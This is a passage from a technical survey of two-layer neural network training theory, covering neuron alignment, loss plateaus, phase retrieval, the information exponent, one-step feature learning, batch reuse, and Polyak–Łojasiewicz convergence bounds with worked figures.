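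### When alignment leads to a poor fit

Alignment can also prevent a network from fitting very simple data. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a family of three-sample datasets. In one of them, the inputs are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, the labels are 1, 0.1 and 1, and a constant second coordinate of 1 acts as a bias. Two neurons can fit these points exactly, one with output increasing to the left and the other to the right.

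The only extremal vector of this dataset is (0, 0.7), the direction of a neuron that gives the same output for every input. Every neuron that has a positive outgoing weight and is active on at least one sample turns towards it. These neurons become active on all three samples, and from then on they together compute a linear function. The best linear fit to the three points is the constant 0.7. Training ends at this fit, with the loss reduced from 0.335 to 0.09.

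A neuron active only on the left-hand sample could still lower the loss, but none remains after alignment. Neurons with negative outgoing weights cannot lower it either, because any that reduces the output in the middle, where it is too high, also reduces it on at least one side, where it is too low, and the resulting increase in loss is at least as large as the decrease.

The result holds for networks of any width, even infinite, because the threshold for λ does not depend on the width. Earlier theorems show that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum if the activation function is differentiable or the dataset is infinite. Under those assumptions, there are always neurons pointing in every direction, so one can grow wherever the fit is poor. With ReLU neurons and finite data, early alignment can leave some directions without any neurons.

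The failure depends on the initial weights. The proof assumes that each neuron's outgoing weight starts at least as large, in absolute value, as the length of its incoming weight vector, which keeps the outgoing weight from changing sign during training. Without this condition, some outgoing weights change sign early on, and gradient flow fits the three points. But in a larger experiment without the condition, the network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, on data that needed eight. Boursier and Flammarion leave open whether the same thing happens in classification. They also suspect that such solutions may predict new data well despite fitting the training data poorly, because they are unusually simple.

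### One feature at a time

Once some neurons have grown, the loss drops, and the neurons that are still small respond to a new D computed from the remaining errors. This cycle can repeat many times, which gives the loss curve a staircase shape. On each flat part, the network is near a saddle point where the large neurons have reached a locally optimal fit and the others are still close to zero. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

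Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the description into an algorithm that predicts the time and size of each drop in the loss. The algorithm holds the large neurons fixed while the small ones turn and accumulate growth. When a small neuron reaches size 1, it joins the large ones, which then minimise the loss together. Kunin and colleagues prove that, as the initial scale goes to zero, these predictions become exact for diagonal linear networks, the linear models whose coefficients are products of trained weights. There is still no proof for other two-layer networks. Applied to networks with quadratic activations that learn addition modulo a number, the algorithm predicts that they learn the Fourier components of the task one by one, starting with the largest.

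A plateau of length log(1/λ) is a special case of their growth law. If a neuron's output is proportional to the κ-th power of its overall size r, then r grows at a rate proportional to r^(κ−1) while the neuron is small. A ReLU neuron with a trained outgoing weight has κ = 2, so it grows exponentially. With a quadratic activation instead, κ is 3, and the time to grow from size r to size 1 is proportional to 1/r − 1. With the same constant of proportionality, growing from r = 0.01 takes 99 units of time, compared with 4.6 for the ReLU neuron. Growing from r = 0.0001 takes 9,999 units, compared with 9.2.

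*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* gives a formula for the time of each drop in the loss. With unlimited data and no weight decay, a coefficient whose correct value is w* > 0 grows like α² sinh(w*t) from a small initial scale α. It becomes comparable to w* at about t = 2 log(1/α)/w*. With α = 0.001, this time is 13.8 for w* = 1 and 27.6 for w* = 0.5. Each coefficient then settles quickly compared with the wait before it. The derivation is partly heuristic, but the paper's simulations agree with it closely.

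The data can affect the length of the plateau more than the starting scale does. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies two-layer linear networks with a small initial scale s. The sum of the two layers' weights along the correlation between input and output grows exponentially while their difference decays, as u + v and u − v do in the two-weight example. The length of the plateau is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of that correlation.

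In one of their simulations, s was 10⁻⁵ and the inputs varied 21 times as much in one direction as in the others. By their formula, the plateau would end at a training time of 0.86, compared with 5.8 if the variance were equal in all directions. Making s ten times smaller would delay the end by only 0.18. After the sharp drop, this network's loss continues to fall more gently as the weights adjust along a second direction.

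### Phase retrieval from a random start

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering a vector from the squares of its inner products with known vectors. It arises in X-ray crystallography, where detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. For a known vector x, the label is y = (x·θ*)², where θ* is an unknown vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and the prediction is (x·θ)². Fitting θ amounts to training a single neuron with a quadratic activation.

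The random start has about the same length as θ*, but its component along θ* is small. The squares of the d coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so its component along any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in size.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, split θ into a signal s, its component along θ*, and a remainder of length r at right angles to it. With Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and a loss of one quarter of the average squared error, a step of gradient descent has a simple effect:

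- s gets multiplied by 1 + 3η(1 − s² − r²);
- r gets multiplied by 1 + η(1 − 3s² − 3r²).

The signal's factor is larger than the remainder's by 2η at every step, so the signal grows relative to the remainder. The following run applies these two rules with d = 1,000 and η = 0.1, starting at length 1 with s = 1/√d.

| Iteration | Signal s | Remainder r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
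| 5 | 0.054 | 0.636 | 0.668 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.590 | 0.651 |
| 15 | 0.301 | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| 20 | 0.633 | 0.455 | 0.322 |
| 25 | 0.921 | 0.237 | 0.063 |
| 30 | 0.991 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |

The loss falls by a third in the first five iterations, almost entirely because θ gets shorter. It was too long for a vector with so little signal. The loss then stays near 2/3, its value at the saddle points with s = 0 and r = 1/√3. Near these points, the signal grows by a factor of 1 + 2η per step. It has to grow from 1/√d to order one, so the number of steps on the plateau is proportional to log d.

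Chen and colleagues proved that the same behavior occurs with finite data. Gradient descent takes O(log d) iterations to come within a fixed small distance of θ* or −θ*, and another O(log(1/ε)) to reach accuracy ε. The theorem requires the number of samples n to exceed d only by a factor of a power of log n. In their experiments, with d between 100 and 1,000 and ten times as many samples, the error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of iterations and reached five-digit accuracy within about 200.

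The proof is difficult because gradient descent reuses the same samples at every step, so θ comes to depend on them and the sampling errors may no longer average out. Chen and colleagues compare the run with other runs that each leave out one sample. The runs stay so close together that θ is almost independent of any single sample.

This analysis gives a much better guarantee than general theories of saddle points. Lee and colleagues' theorem implies that gradient descent will eventually find the solution, but it gives no rate. General results on escaping saddles, for gradient descent with added noise, guarantee convergence only after about d³ iterations. For d = 1,000 that is a billion iterations, while the run in the table needs about thirty. The general results have to allow for the worst curvature anywhere in the landscape, but gradient descent from a random start never visits the regions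 where the curvature is that bad.

**Starting near zero.** If θ itself is very small, the prediction (x·θ)² is negligible next to the label, and a gradient step becomes

θ ← (I + (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ) θ.

Every step multiplies θ by the same matrix. This is the power iteration, the classical method for finding a leading eigenvector, except that the power iteration usually rescales the vector after each step. With unlimited data, the matrix multiplies the signal by 1 + 3η and the remainder by 1 + η, which matches the two rules above when s and r are close to zero. Many earlier methods for phase retrieval first computed such an eigenvector and then started gradient descent from it. As Chen and colleagues point out, gradient descent started near zero does nearly the same computation by itself. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021), by Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, draws the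 same comparison for the reconstruction of low-rank matrices.

The smaller the initial θ, the longer this linear stage lasts and the more accurate the direction of θ is at its end. With η = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the signal takes about 35 steps to become ten times as large as the remainder, and it grows by a factor of nearly 10,000 in that time. The prediction is still negligible after those steps only if the initial length of θ is below about 0.0004.

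### How hard the target is to find

The plateau of phase retrieval is short because its signal grows exponentially. For other targets the growth is much slower. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, use a single number to describe the difference. Suppose that the label depends on a Gaussian input only through x·θ*, and that θ has length 1. The expected loss is then a function of the overlap ρ = θ·θ*. Near ρ = 0 it has the form

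loss = constant − cρᵏ + smaller terms.

The information exponent k is the exponent of the lowest power of ρ that appears in the expected loss. In phase retrieval, the expected loss for a θ of length 1 is 1 − ρ², so k = 2. For one ReLU neuron trained to match another, k = 1. If both the target and the model apply the function z³ − 3z to their inner product, the loss is proportional to 1 − ρ³, so k = 3.

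The slope of the loss with respect to the overlap ρ is proportional to ρᵏ⁻¹. In d = 10,000 dimensions, a random start has an overlap of about 0.01, where the slope is c for k = 1, 0.02c for k = 2 and 0.0003c for k = 3. Under gradient flow, the time the overlap takes to become large is of order 1 if k = 1, log d if k = 2, and d^((k−2)/2) if k is 3 or more.

Ben Arous and colleagues study online SGD, which uses each sample for exactly one step, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. Sampling noise limits the step size. The gradient from one sample has length about √d and points mostly in a random direction, so with step size δ/d, each step adds a random vector of length about δ/√d. Rescaling θ to length 1 afterwards shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about δ²/(2d). The useful part of the step increases the overlap by about δρᵏ⁻¹/d.

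The useful part outweighs the shrinkage only if δ is at most of order ρᵏ⁻², which is d^(−(k−2)/2) at the start. For k ≥ 3, the weak slope therefore multiplies the number of samples by d^((k−2)/2) twice, once because progress is slow at any given step size and again because the step size has to be smaller. Together with the factor d from the definition of the step size, this gives dᵏ⁻¹ samples. For k = 1 and k = 2, a constant δ is small enough, so the number of samples is of order d. Up to logarithmic factors, these are the thresholds in the theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues.

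| Information exponent | Slope at a random start | Samples for online SGD | Order of magnitude for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Constant | d | 10⁴ |
| k = 2 | d^(−1/2) | d log d | 10⁵ |
| k = 3 | d^(−1) | d² | 10⁸ |
| k ≥ 3 in general | d^(−(k−1)/2) | dᵏ⁻¹ | 10^(4(k−1)) |

Training therefore has a search phase, in which the overlap rises from 1/√d to a visible size, and a descent phase, in which the loss falls quickly and nearly without randomness. Except for the easiest targets, the search uses almost all the data. For k = 3, the time remaining at overlap ρ is roughly proportional to 1/ρ. If the overlap starts at 0.01, half the time has passed when it reaches 0.02, and 90% when it reaches 0.1. The loss would look almost flat on a plot during this period, because it has completed only about a thousandth of its total fall when the overlap reaches 0.1.

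With k = 3, the sign of the initial overlap matters too. The slope pushes the overlap upwards whether it is positive or negative, so a run that starts at −0.01 moves towards zero and slows down there. Half of all random starts have a negative overlap and therefore this problem. With k = 2, a negative overlap moves towards −1 instead, which is an equally good solution.

### Whether more neurons shorten the search

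A wide network has many random starting directions, and one of them may by chance be a better starting point than the rest. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. They trained a network of p neurons with quadratic activations on the outputs of a similar network with p* neurons, again using each sample once.

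The loss first drops quickly as the neurons adjust their lengths. The squared length of each neuron settles at p/(p + 2) times its initial value. For a single neuron (p = 1), this is the 1/3 from the phase retrieval example. A plateau follows, during which the neurons' overlaps with the target neurons grow exponentially from about 1/√d. While the overlaps are small, the neurons do not influence one another, so each has to escape the plateau on its own. At the saddle point that causes the plateau, the loss curves downwards in very few directions, only about three for every 10,000 flat ones when there are three target neurons and 10,000 input dimensions.

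Bocchi and colleagues scale the step size in proportion to the width p, because the fastest step size in their numerical tests grew that way. The growth rate of the overlaps then depends only on p*, and the width changes only a constant in front of the exponential. For three target neurons in 10,000 dimensions, their formula implies that the loss takes about seven per cent less time to fall by ten per cent with 30 trained neurons than with 3.

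The overlaps during the plateau still contain information about where training will end. When p* is greater than 1, the network has a continuous family of zero-loss solutions, related by rotations among the neurons. For small step sizes, Bocchi and colleagues identify a quantity, computed from the overlaps, that stays constant throughout training and singles out the solution closest to the initial weights. The tiny random overlaps at the start therefore determine which solution the network reaches.

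Width can matter more in other problems. *Global Convergence and Geometric Characterization of Slow to Fast Weight Evolution* (Long, Yin and Xin, 2020) analyses ReLU networks on two classes that lie in orthogonal subspaces. Training is slow until the neurons' directions have spread out enough to surround the origin, and fast afterwards. A wider network is more likely to meet this condition at a random initialisation. This spreading differs from what happens with a small initialisation, where the neurons bunch together.

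### Why some starts are fast and others slow

Much of the difference between these plateaus and Wang and Ma's fast drop comes from the scale of the output layer. For the two-sample dataset of x and −x, starting both layers at a scale of 0.001 makes the squared gradient about a million times smaller than with Wang and Ma's outgoing weights. The outputs then need a training time of about 14 to reach order one, which is 1,400 iterations at η = 0.01, compared with the 44 that the binary theorem covers.

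Diagonal linear networks show the same contrast within one model. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* finds that when the initial scale α is large, the training loss falls within a time of order 1/α², without a plateau. The curvature is also larger at this scale, so the step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/α², but the loss still falls in only a moderate number of iterations.

The step size matters in relation to the incoming weights. A neuron has turned once its incoming weights have changed by about their own initial length. One step changes them by η|aₖ|‖Dₖ‖, so the turn takes roughly

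‖bₖ‖ / (η|aₖ|‖Dₖ‖)

steps. In Wang and Ma's binary theorem, the incoming weights are so small that this number is below one, which is why a single step sorts all the neurons. If the two layers start at the same scale, the number is 1/(η‖Dₖ‖), or 200 steps for the example with η = 0.01.

Neither change removes a plateau caused by the target. Wang and Ma's separation condition ensures that all active samples push a neuron in the same direction, so the gradient is informative from the first step. In phase retrieval, the average of y times x is zero, and the gradient points towards θ* only to the extent that θ already overlaps with θ*. A larger output layer would amplify both this weak signal and the sampling noise.

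The fast and slow results also concern different losses. Wang and Ma bound the loss on a fixed training set, while the information exponent concerns the expected loss on new data. A wide network in the lazy regime can quickly lower its training loss, even on a hard target, by fitting the individual samples. Diagonal linear networks with a large initial scale do this when they have fewer samples than coefficients. Their training loss drops at once, but the solution predicts new data poorly.

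## What a single large gradient step can learn

In phase retrieval, gradient descent needs many steps because the signal in each one is weak at first. A single step can find the target's direction if it averages the gradient over enough samples, and a large step size then gives that direction a strong influence on every neuron. Several theoretical studies since 2022 analyse an idealised version of this, in which the first layer is trained for one or two large steps and then frozen, and only the second layer is fitted after that. The output is linear in the second layer's weights, so fitting them is an ordinary regression problem, and only the first steps involve non-convex optimisation.

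### Where the first gradient points

Suppose that the inputs have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates and that the label depends on only a few directions: y = g(u₁·x, …, uᵣ·x), with r much smaller than d. The network's outputs start at or near zero. A gradient step on the squared error then adds to the incoming weights bₖ the vector

(ηaₖ/n) Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(bₖ·xⱼ) xⱼ,

where σ is the activation function and n is the number of samples in the batch. For ReLU, σ′ is 1 on active samples and 0 on the rest, which gives the same sum over active samples as before.

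For a large batch, the average is close to its expected value, which integration by parts splits into two terms:

E[y σ′(b·x) x] = E[σ′(b·x) ∇y] + E[y σ″(b·x)] b.

Here ∇y is the gradient of the target with respect to the input. The target changes only along u₁, …, uᵣ, so ∇y always lies in the span of these directions, and so does the first term. The second term only rescales the neuron's existing weights, and in high dimensions it is small if the labels average to zero.

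The length of the first term depends on the shape of g. For Gaussian z, the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with one another, so they divide a target into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, work out the contribution of each part for ReLU neurons. If b has length 1, the first term is

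½E[∇y] + Hb/√(2π) + smaller terms,

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target.

The linear part of the target produces ½E[∇y], which is the same vector for every neuron. Neurons with positive outgoing weights move towards it, and the others move away. The update to the weight matrix is then nearly a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of the same vector. The quadratic part produces Hb, which differs between neurons and so can cover several directions. However, its length is only about 1/√d.

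For the target y = (u·x)² − 1, which is phase retrieval with the mean removed, the expected value is exactly

(2ρu − ρ²b)/√(2π), with ρ = u·b.

In 10,000 dimensions, ρ is about 0.01, and the part of the gradient along u is 200 times as long as the part along b. The gradient points almost exactly in the target direction, but its length is only 0.008. Sampling error adds a random vector of length about √(d/n). The batch needs about 1.6d² samples, or 160 million, to make this error shorter than the signal.

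In general, the part of degree k contributes a vector of length about d^(−(k−1)/2), so a single step needs about dᵏ samples to detect it. The information exponent is the lowest nonzero degree present. The table compares these sample counts with those of Ben Arous and colleagues for online SGD.

| Lowest part of the target | Length of the useful gradient | Samples for one large step | Samples for online SGD |
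|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | d | d |
| Quadratic | d^(−1/2) | d² | d log d |
| Cubic | d^(−1) | d³ | d² |

One large step uses fewer updates than online SGD, but not fewer samples. Online SGD benefits from the overlap between the weights and the target as it grows during training, while a single step can use only the small random overlap present at initialization.

### When the signal stands out from the random weights

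The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. For a large random matrix, they fill an interval with a sharp upper edge. Adding a strong enough rank-one matrix produces one singular value beyond this edge, called a spike, whose singular vectors partly align with those of the added matrix. Adding a weaker one does not noticeably change the largest singular value.

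Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculate when the first gradient step produces a spike. They work in the proportional limit, where the number of samples n, the input dimension d and the width m all grow at the same rate. The activation is smooth, and both the activation and the target have a linear part. The outgoing weights have typical size 1/√m, and the step size η is scaled so that the step adds about ημ₁aₖβ̂ to bₖ. Here β̂ is the batch average of yx, and μ₁ is the average slope of the activation. The spike appears if

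ημ₁‖β̂‖ > (m/d)^(1/4).

For a network with tanh activation, m = d neurons and n = 4d samples, and a target with variance 1, half of it from the linear part, the spike appears once η exceeds about 1.9. The cosine of the angle between the spike's direction and the target's linear direction is 0.25 at η = 2 and 0.72 at η = 4. Larger steps cannot raise the cosine above 0.82, because β̂ contains sampling error.

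With 10,000 neurons and η = 4, each weight changes by only about two per cent of its typical size, but the spike stands out because these changes are coordinated across the whole matrix. With the second layer still at its initial values, the loss on new data falls by only about 1.5 per cent. The first layer can therefore contain a good estimate of the target's direction while the loss curve is still almost flat.

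Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, map how the step size and the initial weight scale together determine whether a spike appears. Their simplest case is a linear network with a single weight matrix W, which learns a rank-one matrix W* of size 1 from unlimited data. One step replaces W by (1 − η)W + ηW*, so it shrinks the random part as well as adding signal. If the network has m outputs and the entries of W start at a typical size of s/√d, a step size below 1 produces a spike in one step when

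η/(1 − η) > s(m/d)^(1/4).

This condition has the same quarter power as Ba and colleagues' condition. With half as many outputs as inputs and s = 1, η must be above 0.46, or above 0.89 if the initial weights are ten times larger. Step sizes above 1 overshoot and above 2 diverge, so large initial weights leave only a narrow range of useful step sizes.

In this model, a smaller step delays the spike but does not prevent it. For s = 1, the spike appears after 6 steps with η = 0.1 and after 61 steps with η = 0.01, so the training time (the number of steps times η) is about 0.6 in both cases. Park and colleagues also computed the boundaries for tanh and ReLU networks. For tanh, the first-step boundaries still roughly separated the outcomes after 75 steps, although alignment had spread to smaller step sizes by then.

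### What the second layer can do with the new features

Ba and colleagues then fit the second layer by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They compare the result with two kinds of predictor that do not learn features: the same regression on the initial random first layer, and kernel methods, which are linear models on a fixed set of features. When the number of samples is proportional to d, the kernel methods they consider can learn at most the linear part of the target.

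With a small step, meaning that η stays constant as the network grows, the trained features predict better than the initial ones for any fixed ratios of samples and neurons to input dimensions. The improvement disappears when the width becomes much larger than the input dimension. At any ratio, the trained features never predict better than the best linear predictor, because the step shifts the input to each neuron so little that the activation responds almost linearly to the shift. The same limit applies after any fixed number of small steps.

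When the step size η grows like √m, a single step changes each neuron's incoming weights by about as much as their initial length. Neuron k then computes σ(ξ + cₖz), where z is the input's component along the target direction, ξ is a random projection left over from the initialisation, and cₖ is proportional to aₖ. The second layer can average over neurons with similar values of cₖ, which averages out the random projections and leaves a nonlinear function of z alone.

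For the error function erf, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, the average of erf(ξ + cz) over ξ is erf(cz/√3). Neurons with c close to √3 therefore reproduce the target erf(z), and the prediction error falls to order d/n. In the same setting, a kernel method cannot learn the nonlinear part, so its error stays above a fixed level. Ba and colleagues prove a similar advantage when both the activation and the target are tanh and n/d is large enough.

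This advantage depends on a good match between the activation and the target. The general error bound includes ten times the error that the best such average leaves, so the bound is below the kernel limit only if that error is small. Ba and colleagues expect most targets to need more than one step, even those that depend on a single direction. They also fit the second layer on fresh samples, because the trained first layer depends on the batch used to train it. This procedure is closer to pretraining on one dataset and fitting on another than to ordinary training, which updates both layers together and usually spreads such a large change over many steps.

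### Targets with several directions

Damian and colleagues use the quadratic term Hb to learn more than one direction at once. Their targets are polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions, and H must have rank r, which means that every relevant direction appears in the quadratic part. Their training procedure for a ReLU network has four stages:

1. Subtract the mean and an estimate of the linear part from the labels.
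2. Take one step on the first layer with a step size of order √d, and with a weight decay that exactly cancels the initial weights.
3. Redraw the biases at random.
4. Train only the second layer, with weight decay.

The final prediction adds the mean and the linear part back. Without the first stage, the linear term would be about √d times as large as the quadratic term and would pull all the neurons towards a single direction. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) similarly concludes that, for higher degrees, the hidden units cannot fully specialise in one step unless preprocessing suppresses the lower-degree parts.

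After the second stage, each neuron's weights are nearly proportional to Hbₖ, so they lie close to the r-dimensional target subspace. The second layer only has to fit a polynomial in r dimensions instead of d. The whole procedure needs about d²r + drᵖ samples and rᵖ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that grows if H is nearly singular. Kernel methods need about dᵖ samples. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, the procedure needs roughly 2 million samples, compared with about 10¹² for kernel methods.

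The d² comes from isolating Hb in a single gradient. Other algorithms learn such quadratic functions with about d samples, so the task itself does not require d². The second term, drᵖ, falls to rᵖ if the second layer is trained on fresh data.

In an experiment with ten input dimensions, the target depended on one direction and combined a quadratic and a quartic part of equal variance. Random features and the neural tangent kernel learned only the quadratic part, which left half the variance unexplained. The one-step procedure reached almost zero excess error with as few as 100 neurons. The gradient step found the direction through the quadratic part, and the second layer could then fit the whole function along it.

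The large step makes the network's predictions worse until the second layer adapts. In this set-up, neurons start in pairs with equal incoming and opposite outgoing weights, so the initial output is zero. The two neurons in a pair then receive opposite updates, and since the weight decay cancels their old weights, they end up with opposite incoming weights. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the network computes a linear function of the input until the biases change. But the first stage has already removed the linear part of the labels, so apart from small estimation errors, the network's output is uncorrelated with what remains and therefore increases the expected loss.

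The subspace also helps with other tasks. Damian and colleagues trained the first layer on the target above and then refitted the second layer to a cubic function of the same direction. If the first stage used at least d² samples, the number of new samples needed for useful predictions did not depend on d. With d samples or fewer in the first stage, the network had to learn the cubic function almost from scratch, which took about d³ samples.

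Li and Lin (2025), in *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models*, propose a "feature error measure" to track this kind of progress, which the current network's loss does not measure. The feature error measure scores how well a predictor could do with the current features by combining the part of the target that the features cannot express with the statistical error of fitting the rest. In the simplified models they analyse, it falls during training, sometimes steadily and sometimes in distinct phases.

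### Using the same batch twice

The requirement on H excludes targets such as y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x. For targets of degree p without a quadratic part, Damian and colleagues give a heuristic lower bound of about d^(p/2) samples. The bound applies to algorithms that use the labels only through averages of y times some function of the input, which include gradient descent on the squared error if each step uses fresh samples.

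Reusing a batch changes the situation. The first step changes a neuron's response to sample i, bₖ·xᵢ, by

(ηaₖ/n) Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(bₖ·xⱼ) xⱼ·xᵢ.

The term with j = i contains ‖xᵢ‖², which is about d. If n is proportional to d, this single term is comparable in size to the random sum of all the others. So after the step, the neuron's response to each training sample depends partly on that sample's own label, even if the neuron's weights still have no visible component along u. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) call this "hidden progress" in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*.

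On the second pass, σ′(bₖ·xᵢ) depends on yᵢ, so the gradient along u contains averages of y²z, y³z and higher powers as well as yz. For y = z³ − 3z, the averages of yz and y²z are both zero, but the average of y³z is 324, so the second step can find the direction u.

Dandi and colleagues prove that two steps on the same batch of order d samples are enough to reach every direction along which some polynomial function of the label has a linear correlation with the input. They tested the cubic target in 5,000 dimensions with a batch of 15,000 samples. Two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with u, while steps on fresh batches gave none. Online SGD would need on the order of d² samples, which is 25 million in this case.

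Symmetric targets remain hard. If z and −z always give the same label, as in phase retrieval, every function of the label has zero correlation with z, and reusing batches of order d samples still does not help within any fixed number of steps. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result for phase retrieval, because their number of iterations grows like log d.

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, extend the comparison to networks whose width grows in proportion to d. For step sizes of order m^α₁ and m^α₂, with both exponents below ½, the second step can add at most α₂/(½ − α₁) new directions, rounded down. If α₁ + α₂ is below ½, it adds none. Two steps on the same batch are then equivalent to one step with the combined step size, so reusing the batch helps within two steps only if the steps are large.

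Their simulation used the cubic target with 14,000 dimensions, 20,000 neurons, 40,000 samples and step sizes of about 20 and 52. The first step produced one spike, whose direction was pure sampling noise because the target has no linear part. A second step on the same batch produced another spike, which aligned with the target. When the second step used a fresh batch instead, no singular direction aligned with the target.

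Ordinary training passes over the same data many times, so reuse is the more realistic assumption. Dandi and colleagues also suggest that real datasets contain many similar samples, so even a single pass may have some of the same effect as reusing data.

### Uneven inputs and joint training

Independent Gaussian coordinates have the same variance in every direction, so any preferred direction in the gradient must come from the labels or from sampling noise. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyses Gaussian inputs with one dominant direction, along which the standard deviation is n^ν. For smooth activations and ν below ¼, the first gradient is approximately rank one. Between ¼ and ½, it can become rank two, with one part that depends on the prediction errors and another along the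 dominant input direction. Above ½, the dominant input direction can completely dominate the gradient, whether or not it helps to predict the label. ReLU makes this dominance worse because it weakens the part that depends on the errors, compared with smooth activations.

In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) return to evenly distributed Gaussian inputs but train both layers together, using each sample once. They separate the first-layer weights into a part within the target's subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part has nothing useful to learn, yet it also develops spikes, because the updates of different neurons share a dependence on the label. In simulations with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,000 ReLU neurons, the largest eigenvalue of the orthogonal part's covariance reached about 63 after 2,000 steps, compared with an upper edge of 4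 for the initial random weights. These spikes make predictions more variable. Freezing the directions of the orthogonal part gave better predictions on new data than training them.

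## How late-phase analyses work, and what joins the two

Early-phase proofs show that the gradient is large by analyzing what the neurons do just after a random start. A late-phase analysis starts much later, once the loss is already below some threshold, and usually ignores how training got there. It shows that the gradient cannot be small unless the loss is small too. Combined with the descent inequality, this bound gives a convergence rate, and some analyses also identify the limit.

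### Bounding the gradient by the loss

The simplest bound of this kind is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It holds on a region if some fixed μ > 0 satisfies

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f*)

at every point θ of the region, where f* is the lowest value of the loss. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a very short proof that gradient descent then converges geometrically. With step size 1/L, where L is the limit on the curvature, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). By the PL condition, this is at least (μ/L)(f − f*). Every step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/L of the excess loss, and after k steps

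f(θₖ) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵏ (f(θ₀) − f*).

The proof does not require convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which curves downwards between about 0.96 and 2.19 but satisfies the condition everywhere with μ = 1/32. Its curvature never exceeds 8, so each step removes at least 1/256 of the excess loss from any starting point. An analysis based on strong convexity near the minimum would cover only starting points within about 0.96 of it.

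The PL condition makes every stationary point a global minimum, so it cannot hold everywhere for a network with saddle points. In the two-weight example, the squared gradient is exactly 4(u² + v²) times the loss, so the largest μ that works at a given point is 2(u² + v²). This is 0.0004 at (0.01, 0.01), where the tabulated run starts, and zero at the saddle. Once the loss is below ¼, however, uv is above ½, so u² + v² is above 1 and μ is above 2.

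The tabulated run reaches this region at iteration 48. From then on, the bound guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least 18 per cent. Near (1, 1), where μ is 4, the guaranteed reduction rises to 36 per cent, which matches the actual rate at the end of the table. The late-phase argument cannot be used to work out how many iterations the run needs to reach the region.

Weaker bounds on the gradient give slower rates. Suppose f* is zero and the squared gradient is proportional to f^q with q > 1. Under gradient flow, the loss then falls like t^(−1/(q−1)). Two cases that occur in neural networks are q = 2, which gives 1/t, and q = 4/3, which gives 1/t³.

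### How an extra neuron breaks the condition

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies a student network of n ReLU neurons that learns to reproduce a teacher network of k neurons. The inputs are Gaussian, all outgoing weights are fixed at 1, and the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. If n = k, the loss is strongly convex near every global minimum, with a curvature of at least 0.09 in every direction at the minimum itself. Gradient descent that starts close enough to a global minimum therefore converges geometrically.

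With even one extra neuron, this is no longer true. If no neuron is zero at a global minimum, every neighbourhood of that minimum contains points where the loss curves downwards in some direction, and the PL condition fails there too.

The case of one teacher neuron v and two students shows why. The students fit the teacher perfectly if both equal v/2. Now tilt them in opposite directions, to v/2 + εu and v/2 − εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Their sum is still v, so the output remains correct on every input for which both students are active or both are inactive. It is wrong only on a thin wedge of inputs that activate one of the two. For small ε, a direct calculation gives

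- a loss of 8ε³/(3π);
- a squared gradient of 32ε⁴/π².

The ratio of half the squared gradient to the loss f is then 6ε/π, which tends to zero with ε, so no fixed μ is small enough. The squared gradient is proportional to f^(4/3), so under gradient flow from this position the loss falls like 0.41/t³. With a single student, this ratio is close to 1 near the minimum, and the loss falls geometrically.

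Such directions are rare. Safran and colleagues show that near the minimum, the gradient has a substantial component along the line to it, except where the displacements of neurons that share a teacher neuron nearly cancel. But gradient descent removes other errors faster, so errors that nearly cancel can still dominate the end of training.

Extra neurons help earlier in training. In experiments that Safran and colleagues cite, gradient descent from a standard random start often got stuck in poor local minima when n = k. This was much rarer with one extra neuron, and with two it never happened in networks of up to 20 neurons. Safran and colleagues partly explain this by proving that splitting a suitable neuron into two parallel parts turns a poor local minimum into a saddle. Their proof assumes that the lengths of the neurons add up to at most k, which was true of every minimum they found.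 A fast rate near the solution is therefore a poor guide to how easily training gets there from a random start.

### Margins in classification

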